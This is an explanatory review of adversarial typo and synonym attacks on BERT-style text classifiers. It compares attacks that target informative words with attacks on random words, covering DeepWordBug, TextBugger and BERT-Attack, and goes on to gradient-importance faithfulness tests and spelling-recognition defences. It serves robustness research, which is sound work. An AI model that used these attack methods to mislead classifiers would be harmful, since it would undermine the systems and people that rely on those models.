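Different misspellings of the same word probably do affect BERT differently. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked a BERT classifier on SST-2 with single-character edits. A sentence had on average about 214 positions where the attack could replace, delete or insert a character. The attack scored each position by how much the loss changed when a space was put there, then tried every character in its alphabet at the $n$ highest-scoring positions. The success rate kept rising as $n$ increased from 1 to 70, but only a little after 20. With 20 positions, one edit flipped about 64% of the correctly labelled sentences, compared with 26% for Sun's targeted typo. This is partly because the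 attack could use any character, including a space that cuts a word in two.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran the attack on $n$ positions picked at random, with the same characters to try at each. The attack did much better at the scored positions for every $n$. Position therefore mattered even when both versions made one edit and tried the same number of edits per sentence, apart from the extra runs needed for scoring. This is good evidence that searching over edits cannot account for the whole gap, though the score came from a trial edit, not a gradient.

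Errors found by search can also be fragile. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), masking 5% of the words restored the correct label in up to 63% of the news stories that BERT had misclassified after word-replacement attacks. This suggests that many of the attacks had moved the text only slightly past the classifier's decision boundary.

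The type of misspelling matters as well as which word is misspelled. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested large language models on school maths problems and found that errors typical of scanned text split words more than any other type but left accuracy close to normal.

### When the attack can change as many words as it likes

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods while keeping the allowed changes the same. Their attacks replaced words with similar words instead of misspelling them. One group of attacks went through a text word by word, gave each word the replacement that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct label, and stopped when the predicted label changed. Some took the words in order of importance, including one that measured importance by the gradient norm, as Sun and colleagues did. Another took them in random order.

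Each word could change only once, and the attacks did not change stopwords. There was no limit on the number of changed words, so the random order could eventually reach every word that the gradient order could. The table shows results for BERT on 500 sentences from film reviews, with three sources of replacements: words with similar vectors, and two databases of word meanings, HowNet and WordNet.

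| Source of replacements | Success, gradient order (%) | Success, random order (%) | Words changed, gradient order (%) | Words changed, random order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar vectors | 19.8 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| HowNet | 56.6 | 48.8 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| WordNet | 53.4 | 53.4 | 14.6 | 17.3 |

Ordering words by gradient raised the success rate by at most 7.8 points over random order, and it made no difference with WordNet replacements. With HowNet replacements, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, random order did better than gradient order (82.6% against 68.4%).

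The random order changed 17% to 20% more words than the gradient order, which is a third to half a word more in a 20-word sentence. These averages cover only the texts that every attack flipped. They exclude the texts on which the random order failed, so they may understate the difference.

The saving was larger on Yelp business reviews, which are much longer. There the random order changed 23% to 34% more words and ran the model 11% to 48% more often, while on the film reviews the two orders needed about the same number of runs. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the order matters, because rankings based on removing words beat the random order at all but the smallest numbers of runs. Their results fit the crossover in Sun's figures, where targeted typos did more damage when there were few typos, but random typos eventually did more.

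One column of the table is probably weak evidence about ranking, because ranking words makes little difference when an attack can't change most of them. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, calculated that the average word had only 0.72 replacements with vectors as similar as Yoo and colleagues required. Words with at least one replacement had 2.63 on average, so roughly three quarters of the words had none.

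Berger and colleagues then removed the similarity limits and separated the order of the words from the choice of replacement. They attacked BERT on film reviews, with up to 50 candidate replacements per word.

| Order of words | Choice of replacement | Success (%) | Words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By importance (removing each word) | Most harmful candidate | 99.8 | 16.4 |
| Random | Most harmful candidate | 99.6 | 20.2 |
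| Random | One candidate at random | 68.3 | 50.6 |

Removing the ranking lowered the attack's success rate by 0.2 points, and also removing the search for a harmful replacement lowered it by another 31.3 points. Without the ranking, the attack changed about a quarter more words, and without the search as well, it changed two and a half times as many as that. Even this last attack was not completely random, because it kept a random replacement only if that replacement made the model less confident in the correct label.

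*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) also tested an attack that started with the *least* important words. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% when the attack started with the most important words, 20.2% when it used a random order, and 27.2% when it started with the least important. Starting with the least important words still reduced accuracy by three quarters as much as starting with the most important, but it changed 15.0% of the words rather than 8.8%.

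These results don't show that all words are equally important. If an attack can try every word in a text, its success rate mostly measures whether the text contains enough words it can exploit. The order in which it tries words affects how soon it finds the exploitable ones. Tests that give both versions of the attack the same number of changes are closer to Sun's comparison at K = 1.

### When both versions get the same number of changes

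Jin and colleagues repeated their synonym attack on random words, and it did far less damage to BERT's accuracy. They kept the synonym search and the share of changed words the same, so neither obviously explains the gap.

Two details may have put the random version at a disadvantage. The ranked attack stopped as soon as the label flipped, so it could make few changes to easy reviews and more to hard ones, changing 16.7% of words on average. If the random version changed a fixed 16.7% of every review, it couldn't make more changes to the hard ones. Jin and colleagues also describe stopword removal as part of the ranking step, which they took out for the random version. The random version may therefore have wasted some of its changes on words like *the*.

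Figures from Berger and colleagues make such a disadvantage plausible. Their random-order attack changed 20.2% of the words on average and flipped the classifier's prediction for nearly every review, whereas Jin's random version changed 16.7% and flipped about a fifth. The comparison is loose because Berger and colleagues removed the limits on how far a replacement could differ from the original word.

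Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* and compared it with random choice on eight datasets. They tested a recurrent network that reads whole words and a convolutional network that reads characters, allowing up to 30 single-character edits per text. Each edit replaced a letter with a random one, without trying alternatives on the model, so a text given to the word-level network could contain up to 30 misspelled words. The results on four of the datasets are fairly representative.

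| Dataset | Average words per text | No typos | Random words | Largest gradient | Largest effect when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 41 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 48.5 | 36.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 83 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 40.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 130 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 88.4 | 37.8 |
| Spam emails | 190 | 96.4 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 39.1 |

*Accuracy of the word-level network in %, with up to 30 misspelled words per text.*

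The last column uses a score for how much the model's output changes when the unknown token replaces a word. Averaged over all eight datasets, typos in the highest-scoring words lowered accuracy by 63% of its original value, compared with 7% for typos in random words. For the character-level network, the averages were 49% and 11%.

The large gap in this experiment comes partly from a search over words. Scoring replaces each word in turn with the unknown token, which is exactly what a typo does to this word-level network, so scoring tests the attack on every word. A search over misspellings can't explain the gap, because the network turns nearly every misspelling into the same unknown token.

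Sun's gradient norm involves no such trial run, and in Gao's experiment the gradient was a much weaker guide to which words to change. On the spam emails, changing the words it picked did less damage than changing random words. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gradient is not a good measure of a word's importance.

Misspelling 30 random words, about three quarters of an average news text, supposedly lowered the score by only 1.2 points, which looks suspiciously small. In a 41-word text, any two sets of 30 words share at least 19, so the random typos should have hit many of the important words too. It seems more likely that the random test changed fewer than 30 words, perhaps because it drew the same position more than once or hit the padding that fills up short texts. Padding would also explain why random typos did the most damage in the spam emails, which were the longest texts. Gao and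 colleagues don't describe how they drew the positions, so this is a guess.

In other comparisons, the random and targeted attacks differed in more than which words they changed. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked three older sentiment classifiers. Changing a random 10% of the words succeeded on 0.8% to 2.7% of texts, while their full attack succeeded on 80% to 95% and changed a similar or smaller share of words. They conclude that an attacker has to choose important words. But the full attack also tried five kinds of edit on each word and kept the most harmful, and they describe no such search for the random version.

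Li and colleagues' comparison of their attack with DeepWordBug gives a rough idea of how much the choice of edit matters, because both attacks rank words but DeepWordBug picks its misspellings at random. The comparison used IMDB reviews and ten sentiment systems, most of them online services. On average, DeepWordBug succeeded on 51% of texts while changing 10% of the words, and Li and colleagues' attack succeeded on 89% while changing 4.5%. Their attack also picked out important sentences first and sometimes substituted whole words, so the choice of edit doesn't explain all of the difference.

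In *Breaking BERT* (2021), an attack on a system that finds names in text succeeded 37.3% of the time when it ranked the words and 9.5% when it did not. The version without a ranking also changed half as many words, 6.9% against 13.8%. That may only mean that it succeeded on the easiest texts, but the two versions clearly did not change the text by the same amount.

*LimeAttack* (2023) compared choosing words by importance with choosing them at random, and let both versions run BERT up to 1,000 times per text. Random choice lowered the success rate by only 9% on film reviews and 6% on SST-2, and it changed more words. Since 1,000 runs is a generous limit for short sentences, the result resembles those from the tests without a cap on changes.

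### What else differs between informative and random words

A targeted typo usually lands in a different kind of word from a random one, as well as a more important one. Length is the simplest example. A longer word has more possible misspellings, which gives a search more chances. Suppose that two words are equally important and that any misspelling of either flips the label 3% of the time. If the search finds 20 misspellings of the long word and 5 of the short one, and the tries are independent, it flips the label in

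$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 46\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.97^{5} \approx 14\%$$

of cases. That gap would come entirely from the number of tries. It probably affects the least-informative setting most, because many of those typos fell in words such as *the* and *it*.

Frequency could also contribute, as it may have with misspelled names in search queries. The errors an attack introduces can also have a frequency effect. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* notes that synonym attacks often insert words that are rare in the training data or more common in texts with a different label. In those cases, some of the damage comes from the new word rather than the loss of the old one.

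Nouns and adjectives tend to be longer and rarer than articles and pronouns, and they carry more of the meaning. The tests on search queries suggested that an importance score might beat random choice largely by avoiding stopwords. Every version of Yoo's attacks skipped stopwords, which may be one reason the random order did so well.

Another possible objection is that Sun's program used the true label to compute the gradients, information that someone making typos by accident doesn't have. For a classifier with two labels, this turns out not to affect the choice of word. Let $m$ be the difference between the model's raw scores for the correct and the wrong label, so that the probability of the correct label is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. The gradient of the loss at the $i$-th piece is

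$$\nabla_{e_i}\left(-\log p\right) = -(1 - p)\,\nabla_{e_i} m,$$

and if the program used the wrong label instead, it would be

$$\nabla_{e_i}\left(-\log (1 - p)\right) = p\,\nabla_{e_i} m.$$

Each factor, $1 - p$ or $p$, is the same for every piece of the sentence, so the word with the largest gradient norm is the same whichever label is used. The typo search still needed the true label to tell which misspellings did harm. In question answering, the model chooses among thousands of possible spans, so the true answer can also affect which word ranks first.

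### A fairer test

A fairer experiment would compare the word with the largest gradient norm in each sentence to a word with a small norm from the same sentence. The two words would have similar length and frequency, the same part of speech, and the same number of subword pieces. A 19-word sentence will often contain no good match. Using a matched word from another sentence would introduce other differences, so it is probably better to drop the sentence, or to keep all the words and estimate the effect of each property statistically.

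The experimenter should then draw the typos before running the classifier. Both words should get the same kind of error, such as a swap of the third and fourth letters. The typos in *Noisy Text Data* were blind in this sense, but they fell anywhere in the text. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) puts blind typos in targeted words. It picks the tokens with the highest gradient-based scores and inserts a random letter or digit at a random place in each, which can turn "a young swan" into "a youneg s5wan". It computes the scores on the smallest model that shares a tokenizer with the model under study. Scoring words on one model and testing typos on another makes it less likely that the result reflects a quirk of a single network.

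Each sentence should contain only one typo, so that the program can't alter the same word twice. Sampling perhaps 20 typos per word would give the average and worst cases from the same runs and show how the gap grows with the number of tries. The count should also include wrong answers that a typo turns into right ones, which Sun's procedure couldn't count.

If the classifier's dependence on a few words causes the gap, a typo in the high-scoring word should do clearly more harm than a typo in its match. If length, frequency and part of speech cause the gap, the two typos should do about equal harm. If the typo search causes most of it, the difference should be small for single typos and grow with the number of tries.

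The 872 SST development sentences would probably be enough to detect a difference of the size estimated above. If blind typos flip 9.4% and 2.5% of the sentences, the standard error of the difference is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.094 + 0.025}{872}} \approx 1.2 \text{ percentage points},$$

compared with a difference of 6.9 points. Dropping half of the sentences for want of a match would raise the standard error to about 1.7 points. With 20 typos in each of two words per sentence, the whole experiment would need about 35,000 runs of the classifier.

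## Do the highest-scored words really carry the label?

The view that a few words determine the prediction depends on the importance score identifying those words, and Sun and colleagues relied on the gradient norm as that score. The loss may rise steeply at a word because the word is evidence for the label, as *thrilling* is in a favourable review. But it may also rise steeply because the classifier is unstable at that position, so that unfamiliar word pieces there can change the prediction whatever the original word contributed.

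The gap between targeted and random typos supports the keyword view if large gradients mark evidence for the label. But if large gradients mark words where BERT's prediction is unstable, the gap shows only that BERT is more sensitive to changes in some words and that gradients can be used to locate them. Typos can't distinguish these cases, because each typo both removes a word and puts new word pieces in its place.

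### A steep slope without evidence

The toy scorer that adds up word scores shows how different slope and evidence can be. Suppose it computes each word's score as $v \cdot e_i$, the dot product of the word's embedding with one fixed vector $v$. The total is $s = \sum_i v \cdot e_i$, and its gradient at any word is

$$\nabla_{e_i}\, s = v.$$

The gradient is the same for *thrilling* (+2.4), *slow* (−0.9) and *film* (0), so every word in the sentence ties for the highest score. The norm correctly reflects that a small change to any of the embeddings can do equal harm, but it doesn't show which word carries the label. BERT's layers make the gradient differ from word to word, so its norm may be informative there, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

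Gradients can highlight parts of an input that don't determine its label. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested image classifiers on images made of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block held a handwritten digit, which determined the correct class, and the other held a meaningless pattern. In networks with ordinary training, the gradients were large in both blocks. Shah and colleagues explain that the gradient also highlights places where other images have their digit. In networks trained to withstand small changes to the input, the gradient highlighted only the digit. Text classifiers may behave differently, but Sun's BERT had ordinary training, so its gradients might mislead in the same way.

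Text classifiers show hints of instability too. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), ranking words by gradient was better at finding the words an attack had altered than two rankings based on attention weights. An altered word has often lost its evidence for the label, so its large gradient might reflect instability. However, attacks tend to alter words that were already important, and the method sums gradients over a word's pieces, which favours words split into many pieces. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) describes small edits that considerably changed a text's importance scores without changing the classifier's prediction.

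### Why removing the word doesn't settle it

One way to test whether the top word carries the label is to delete or mask it and see whether accuracy falls. Accuracy may also fall because the classifier has rarely seen text with missing or masked words. Misspelled text has the same problem.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for one trained model, replacing a word does cause the change in output, but the size of that change depends partly on accidents of training. They imagine a BERT that learns to classify single words and never sees the mask token during fine-tuning. Masking any word then gives the same input, a lone mask, and the model's output for it is largely arbitrary. If that output is 0.5, a word with a probability of 0.95 gets an importance of 0.45. If another training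 run gives the mask 0.9, the same word gets an importance of 0.05.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this freedom in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They measured how far BERT's confidence fell when they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores from a film review. They then added a second network that detected such incomplete reviews and made the system output a confidence near zero for them. The fall in confidence grew from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based scores and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random scores, while predictions on complete reviews stayed the same. A removal test can therefore reflect behaviour on incomplete text that is unrelated to how the model classifies normal text.

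This problem may affect Sun's classifier less than most, because the classifier was trained on phrases as well as whole sentences. A review with one word missing is probably closer to its training data than a review with a mask or a misspelling.

### Mask, retrain, score again

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, avoid the problem by training a new model on the damaged text. Their test extends ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a procedure from computer vision, and works like this:

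1. Train a classifier on the complete texts and score every token.
2. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores in every text, including the training texts.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure how well it does on masked test texts.
4. Score the remaining tokens with the new classifier, mask another 10%, and repeat until nothing is left.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens and compare the two curves.

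The new classifier was trained on masked text, so a low score can't be due to unfamiliar masks. If it does worse than the classifier trained on randomly masked text, the top-scored tokens held information about the label that the rest of the text did not provide. Researchers call an importance score faithful if it reflects what the model uses, and this comparison is one way to measure faithfulness.

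Step 4 deals with redundancy. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier may rely on *great* and ignore *liked*, because one approving word is enough. A faithful score then ranks *great* first and *liked* low. The original ROAR keeps that ranking, so it masks *great* and then *movie*. The retrained classifier learns to use *liked* and still performs well, which makes the score look useless even though it was right. Scoring again after retraining solves this, because *liked* now ranks first and is masked next.

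The researchers tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carried the same information about the label and twelve carried none. Recursive ROAR, the version with rescoring, matched the best possible order of removal, but the original ROAR did not. On hospital records used to detect diabetes, which are long and repetitive, the gradient beat random masking only when the researchers rescored after each round. Masking 10% at a time can still leave some redundancy, since a single round may remove several tokens. Masking one token at a time, up to ten, changed the numbers but not the researchers' conclusions.

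To reduce the two curves to one number, they take the area between them and divide it by the largest area they consider possible. Let $b_i$ be the performance with random masking at step $i$, $p_i$ the performance when the score chooses the tokens, and $b_I$ the performance when everything is masked. With steps of width $\Delta x_i$,

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta x_i\,\big[(b_i - p_i) + (b_{i+1} - p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta x_i\,\big[(b_i - b_I) + (b_{i+1} - b_I)\big]}.$$

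Suppose that random masking gives 90%, 80% and 50% with none, half and all of the words masked, while masking by importance gives 90%, 60% and 50%. The area between the two curves is 10, and the area between the random curve and the 50% floor is 25, so RACU is 40%. A RACU of 0% means that masking by importance does no more damage than random masking. Reaching 100% would require the first round of masking to destroy all the information in the text, which is hardly possible when a review has several opinion words.

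### What the test found for sentiment

Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa and an older recurrent network (LSTM) that combines its word vectors using attention weights.

| Score | SST, RoBERTa | SST, LSTM | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 26.1 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 3.1 |
| Gradient × input | 18.6 | 28.0 | 16.9 | 28.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
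| Attention weights | – | 15.7 | – | 29.8 |

*RACU in %, averaged over five training runs.*

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over 50 points between an all-zero input and the real one, then multiplies that average by the real input. In the toy scorer, this recovers each word's exact score.

For RoBERTa, the gradient norm clearly beat chance on both sentiment tasks, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 28 on SST. The words with the largest gradients therefore carried more information about the label than random words did, which favours the evidence reading for a model like Sun's. BERT and RoBERTa have the same basic design, though Madsen and colleagues didn't test BERT itself. They also computed the gradient slightly differently from Sun, using the raw score of the correct label and differentiating with respect to a code for each token's vocabulary entry, not its embedding.

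The LSTM results show that the highest-scored words can't be assumed to carry the label. On IMDB, the gradient norm was no better than chance within the margin of error, yet integrated gradients reached 32.5 on the same network. Some words in those reviews therefore did carry the label, and the gradient norm missed them. Multiplying the gradient by the input improved the LSTM's results a lot, as it would for the toy scorer, but made RoBERTa's worse.

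The ranking also changes with the task. On two sets of artificial question-answering problems, the plain gradient was the best of the three scores for RoBERTa, with RACU values of 64.2 and 57.8, against 48.2 and 42.0 for integrated gradients. These problems were much simpler than SQuAD, and the researchers masked the passages but not the questions, so the result is weak evidence about Sun's misspelled questions.

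Madsen and colleagues found that performance often fell most when the first 10% to 20% of tokens were masked, and that the scores became noisy after that. The pattern was clearest in the artificial questions and the medical records. If it also holds for SST, the scores are most trustworthy for the top two to four tokens of a 20-token sentence. That would be enough for Sun's experiment at K = 1, which needs only the top word, but it would be another reason to distrust the results at larger typo budgets.

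### How masking can reveal the answer

Masking sometimes makes a text *easier* to classify, because Madsen and colleagues compute their scores from the correct label. Suppose *bad* scores highest in negative reviews, and the program masks it in all of them. The word then survives only in positive reviews, perhaps in "not bad", and a new classifier can learn that *bad* means positive. Even *and* could reveal the label. If it is slightly more common in positive reviews and the program masks it in all of them, any review that still contains *and* must be negative.

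This is label leakage, and it probably explains why RoBERTa's performance rose slightly at 60% masking in one of the artificial question-answering tasks. Because leakage raises performance on the masked text, it can make a score look less faithful in Recursive ROAR than it really is, but not more faithful.

Leakage has the opposite effect in tests that keep the top words and remove the rest. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that when a score uses the correct label, its top words alone can predict the label better than the whole text does. The score can do this by giving low ranks to every word that supports another label. In their example, a hospital note reads "pt [patient] denies chest pain", and leaving out *denies* might raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

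They also proved that a score that doesn't depend on the label can't leak it on average. Sun's gradient norm meets this condition in the sentiment experiment, because with two labels it ranks the words in the same order whichever label the program uses. So leakage is a problem for the tests of importance scores, not for Sun's choice of words.

A more basic limitation of retraining is that every point on the curve comes from a new classifier, so Recursive ROAR shows what RoBERTa tends to do on SST, not what one trained copy does. It can't explain why Sun's BERT failed on a particular review. A new classifier can also learn to use words that the old one ignored, so the test is better at showing which words hold information about the label than which words a given model relies on.

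### One classifier that can read masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, removed the need to retrain. During fine-tuning, they left half the texts in each batch complete and masked the other half at a rate drawn at random between 0% and 100%. The resulting RoBERTa was as accurate on complete text as one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and it could also handle any amount of masking. With ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa did worse on fully masked text than if it had always given the most common label. Hase and colleagues had earlier proposed similar training, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average.

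The researchers then masked and rescored as before, using the same classifier throughout. The classifier never trained on text masked according to the scores, so it could not learn which gaps reveal the label. On SST-2, the gradient norm had a RACU of 40.4, compared with 26.1 under Recursive ROAR.

The higher figure may be too high for Sun's experiment. Learning to handle masks makes a classifier more robust, and Shah and colleagues found that robust image networks had more faithful gradients. The Recursive ROAR figure may be too low because of leakage. For an ordinary BERT, the true figure could lie between the two.

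Both figures compare the gradient with random masking, which is a fairly weak baseline. Hase and colleagues used a stronger one, a random search that tries many sets of words and keeps the best. When every method had the same computing budget, only a local search consistently beat this random search, unlike integrated gradients and LIME.

### Words that support the wrong label

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's 2024 experiment also shows how much a score loses without a sign. They tested signed and unsigned versions of several scores. The signed version separates words that support the correct label from words that count against it, while the unsigned version keeps only the size.

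| Score | Unsigned | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 40.4 | – |
| Gradient × input | 23.5 | −12.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3 | 105.6 |
| Masking each token in turn | 54.9 | 171.3 |

*RACU in % on SST-2, for the RoBERTa classifier that trained on masked text.*

RACU can exceed 100% because its maximum is based on the assumption that masking can only remove information. Masking by a signed score can remove the support for the correct label and leave the words against it, which pushes the classifier to the wrong answer. In the toy scorer's example sentence, masking *thrilling* leaves only *slow* and turns the label negative. Masking by an unsigned score would remove *slow* as well, and the probability of "positive" would rise back to 0.50.

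The choice of which words to mask has a large effect on real accuracy. The published figures imply that accuracy, averaged over all levels of masking, was about 81% when words were masked at random, 69% when they were chosen by gradient norm and 30% when they were chosen by signed scores from masking each token in turn. These estimates assume that accuracy on fully masked sentences is 51%, the share of the more common label.

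A gradient norm has no sign, so Sun and colleagues could not tell whether a top-ranked word supported the correct label or counted against it. When it counted against the label, misspelling it would often have made the classifier more confident in the right answer. The 23.9-point loss from a single targeted typo (K = 1) is therefore probably smaller than the loss from misspelling the word that most supported the label.

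The *Pianist* review is puzzling. If *inspire* pulled the classifier towards "positive", losing it should have strengthened a negative verdict. If the typo did flip the label, as the paper implies, then either *inspire* supported the negative verdict in the context of "should inspire", or the pieces of *inspird* themselves pushed the classifier towards "positive".

The signed version of gradient × input did worse than random masking on SST-2, even though it would work perfectly in the toy scorer. The slope at one point is evidently a poor guide to the direction of a change as large as removing a word. Comparing two possible outputs doesn't supply a sign. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses the gradient of the difference between the scores of two candidate next words in a language model, but then takes its norm, which again is never negative.

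### Comparing models, and sentences with a known answer

Even a perfect score can produce a small gap. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two additive models that each read four features. The features are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Removing them from the largest down and averaging the loss after each step gives

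$$\frac{0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0}{4} = 0.75 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0}{4} = 0.90.$$

The second model gets the better result only because it relies on fewer features. This also makes a single targeted change more damaging. Removing a random feature causes an average loss of 0.25 in both models, but removing the top feature causes 1.6 times that loss in the first model and 2.8 times in the second. The size of Sun's gap depends on both how concentrated the evidence is and how well the gradient norm finds it, and the accuracy figures don't separate these two effects.

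Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each result by the best and worst results that any order of removal could achieve for that model and text. RACU doesn't do this, so part of the difference between RoBERTa and the LSTM may reflect how many words each model uses. But that can't explain the LSTM's low scores for the gradient norm, because integrated gradients produced a much better order for the same network.

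Researchers still haven't agreed on a single test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects removal tests on large language models for how much information each score causes the models to lose. A score can also do well on these tests without finding all the evidence. In *DMDIntel* (2026), masking the words that integrated gradients ranked highest sharply reduced accuracy on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, but the ranking concentrated on a few explicit terms and missed words that mattered through their context. The top words contained much of the evidence for the label, as the keyword view predicts, but a typo study using this ranking would have tested only the most obvious words.

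*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a more direct check. Nobody knows how important each word in an ordinary SST-2 sentence really is, so a poor result may mean that the score is wrong or that the test can't detect a correct one. The paper therefore selects sentences with exactly one word from a hand-made list of sentiment words and pairs each with a copy that lacks only that word. Deleting a positive word should make the model's output less positive. The paper uses these pairs to check scores for a language model's internal features, but they would also suit Sun's classifier. If the gradient norm marks evidence, it should usually be largest at the sentiment word, and deleting that word should move the output in the expected direction. If it marks instability, the largest norm should often fall on some other word, where a misspelling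 flips the label but a deletion changes little.

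## Can a reader or a spelling corrector recover the damaged word?

Suppose a misspelled word carried the label. If people can still work out *inspire* from *inspird*, the text still contained the evidence and BERT failed to use it, so better handling of spelling could prevent the damage. If they can't, the typo removed information that no classifier could recover.

### What people noticed in three seconds

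Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence to look for typos in 100 of the study's test sentences, then averaged the number of sentences in which each person spotted a typo.

| Typo budget K | Most informative words | Random words | Least informative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 33.4 | 28.7 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 33.4 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 44.2 | 38.7 |
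| 5 | 18.8 | 45.6 | 41.3 |

*Average number of sentences, out of 100, in which a person spotted a typo.*

At K = 5, people spotted typos in 18.8 sentences when the typos were in informative words and in 41.3 when they were in uninformative ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that people and BERT are sensitive to different typos. They suggest that errors in words like *the* and *it*, such as *ut* for *it*, stand out because readers know these words so well.

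The results for random typos don't fit that explanation. People noticed typos in random words at least as often as typos in the least informative words, although random selection should pick *the* and *it* less often. Proofreading research also tends to find that people miss errors in words they can predict from context, and *the* and *it* are often predictable.

The number of damaged words per sentence is probably a better explanation. The program stops once the label flips and can misspell the same word more than once, so the sentences with targeted typos probably had fewer wrong words to notice. That would explain why the targeted count hardly rose between K = 1 and K = 5. At K = 1, where each sentence had one typo, the three settings differ by only about four sentences. That could easily be noise, since the targeted count jumps by nine between K = 2 and K = 3.

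Three seconds may also have been too short for some people to reach the typo. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured a normal reading speed of 255 words a minute, at which a 19-word sentence takes about four and a half seconds.

The test's main limit is that it measured whether people noticed a typo, not whether they understood the sentence or could judge its sentiment. One person might overlook *inspird* because they easily read it as *inspire*, while another might notice *ut* and still understand the sentence.

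*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* reports a small but more relevant test, using 50 reviews that a classifier mislabelled after an attack and 50 unchanged reviews. Readers found that 48 of the attacked reviews still expressed the original sentiment, compared with 49 of the unchanged ones. But to keep the text readable, the attack changed only the inner letters of words and left short words and stopwords alone. Sun's typos could also change the first or last letter, as in *0wn* and *inspird*, and may have been somewhat harder to read.

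### What misspellings cost a reader

Rayner and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences. In the damaged versions, about 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped.

| Letters that changed places | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inner letters | probelm | 227 | 11 |
| Last letters | problme | 189 | 26 |
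| First letters | rpoblem | 163 | 36 |

The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, although half said they hadn't understood a few words. People often don't notice such misspellings, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge.

Words with wrong letters are much harder to read than words with swapped letters. Rayner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced inner letters (*pncblem*), tripled when different-looking letters replaced them (*prkylem*), and quadrupled when different-looking letters came at the start (*fyoblem*). Comprehension also suffered in every condition except the one with similar-looking inner letters. Most of these examples have two wrong letters, so a single typo should slow readers less. But neighbouring-key errors, which harmed BERT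 most in Sun's experiment, probably still make words harder for people to read than swaps do.

Misspellings also slow readers down on single words. In *The role of phonology in lexical access in teenagers* (2020), typical teenage readers looked at one kind of misspelled word for 149 milliseconds longer than at the correct word, and teenagers with a history of dyslexia looked at it for 235 milliseconds longer. The delay was shorter when the misspelling sounded like the correct word and looked much like it. People can usually recover a word by spending more time on it, but BERT can't spend extra time on a word because it processes every text in a single pass through the same layers.

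### A word recogniser in front of BERT

A program can try to restore the damaged words before the text reaches the classifier. The recogniser in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so *beautiful* and *beuatiful* have the same representation. A recurrent network reads the sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The researchers trained it on film reviews with added typos.

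When the recogniser can't identify a word, it outputs the unknown token. The researchers tried three ways to handle this: keeping the misspelled word, consulting a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing the misspelled word with the neutral word *a*.

| In front of BERT | Words wrong (%) | Accuracy, no typos | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
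| Nothing | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Ordinary spell checker | 11.2 | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words kept | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, unknown words become *a* | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

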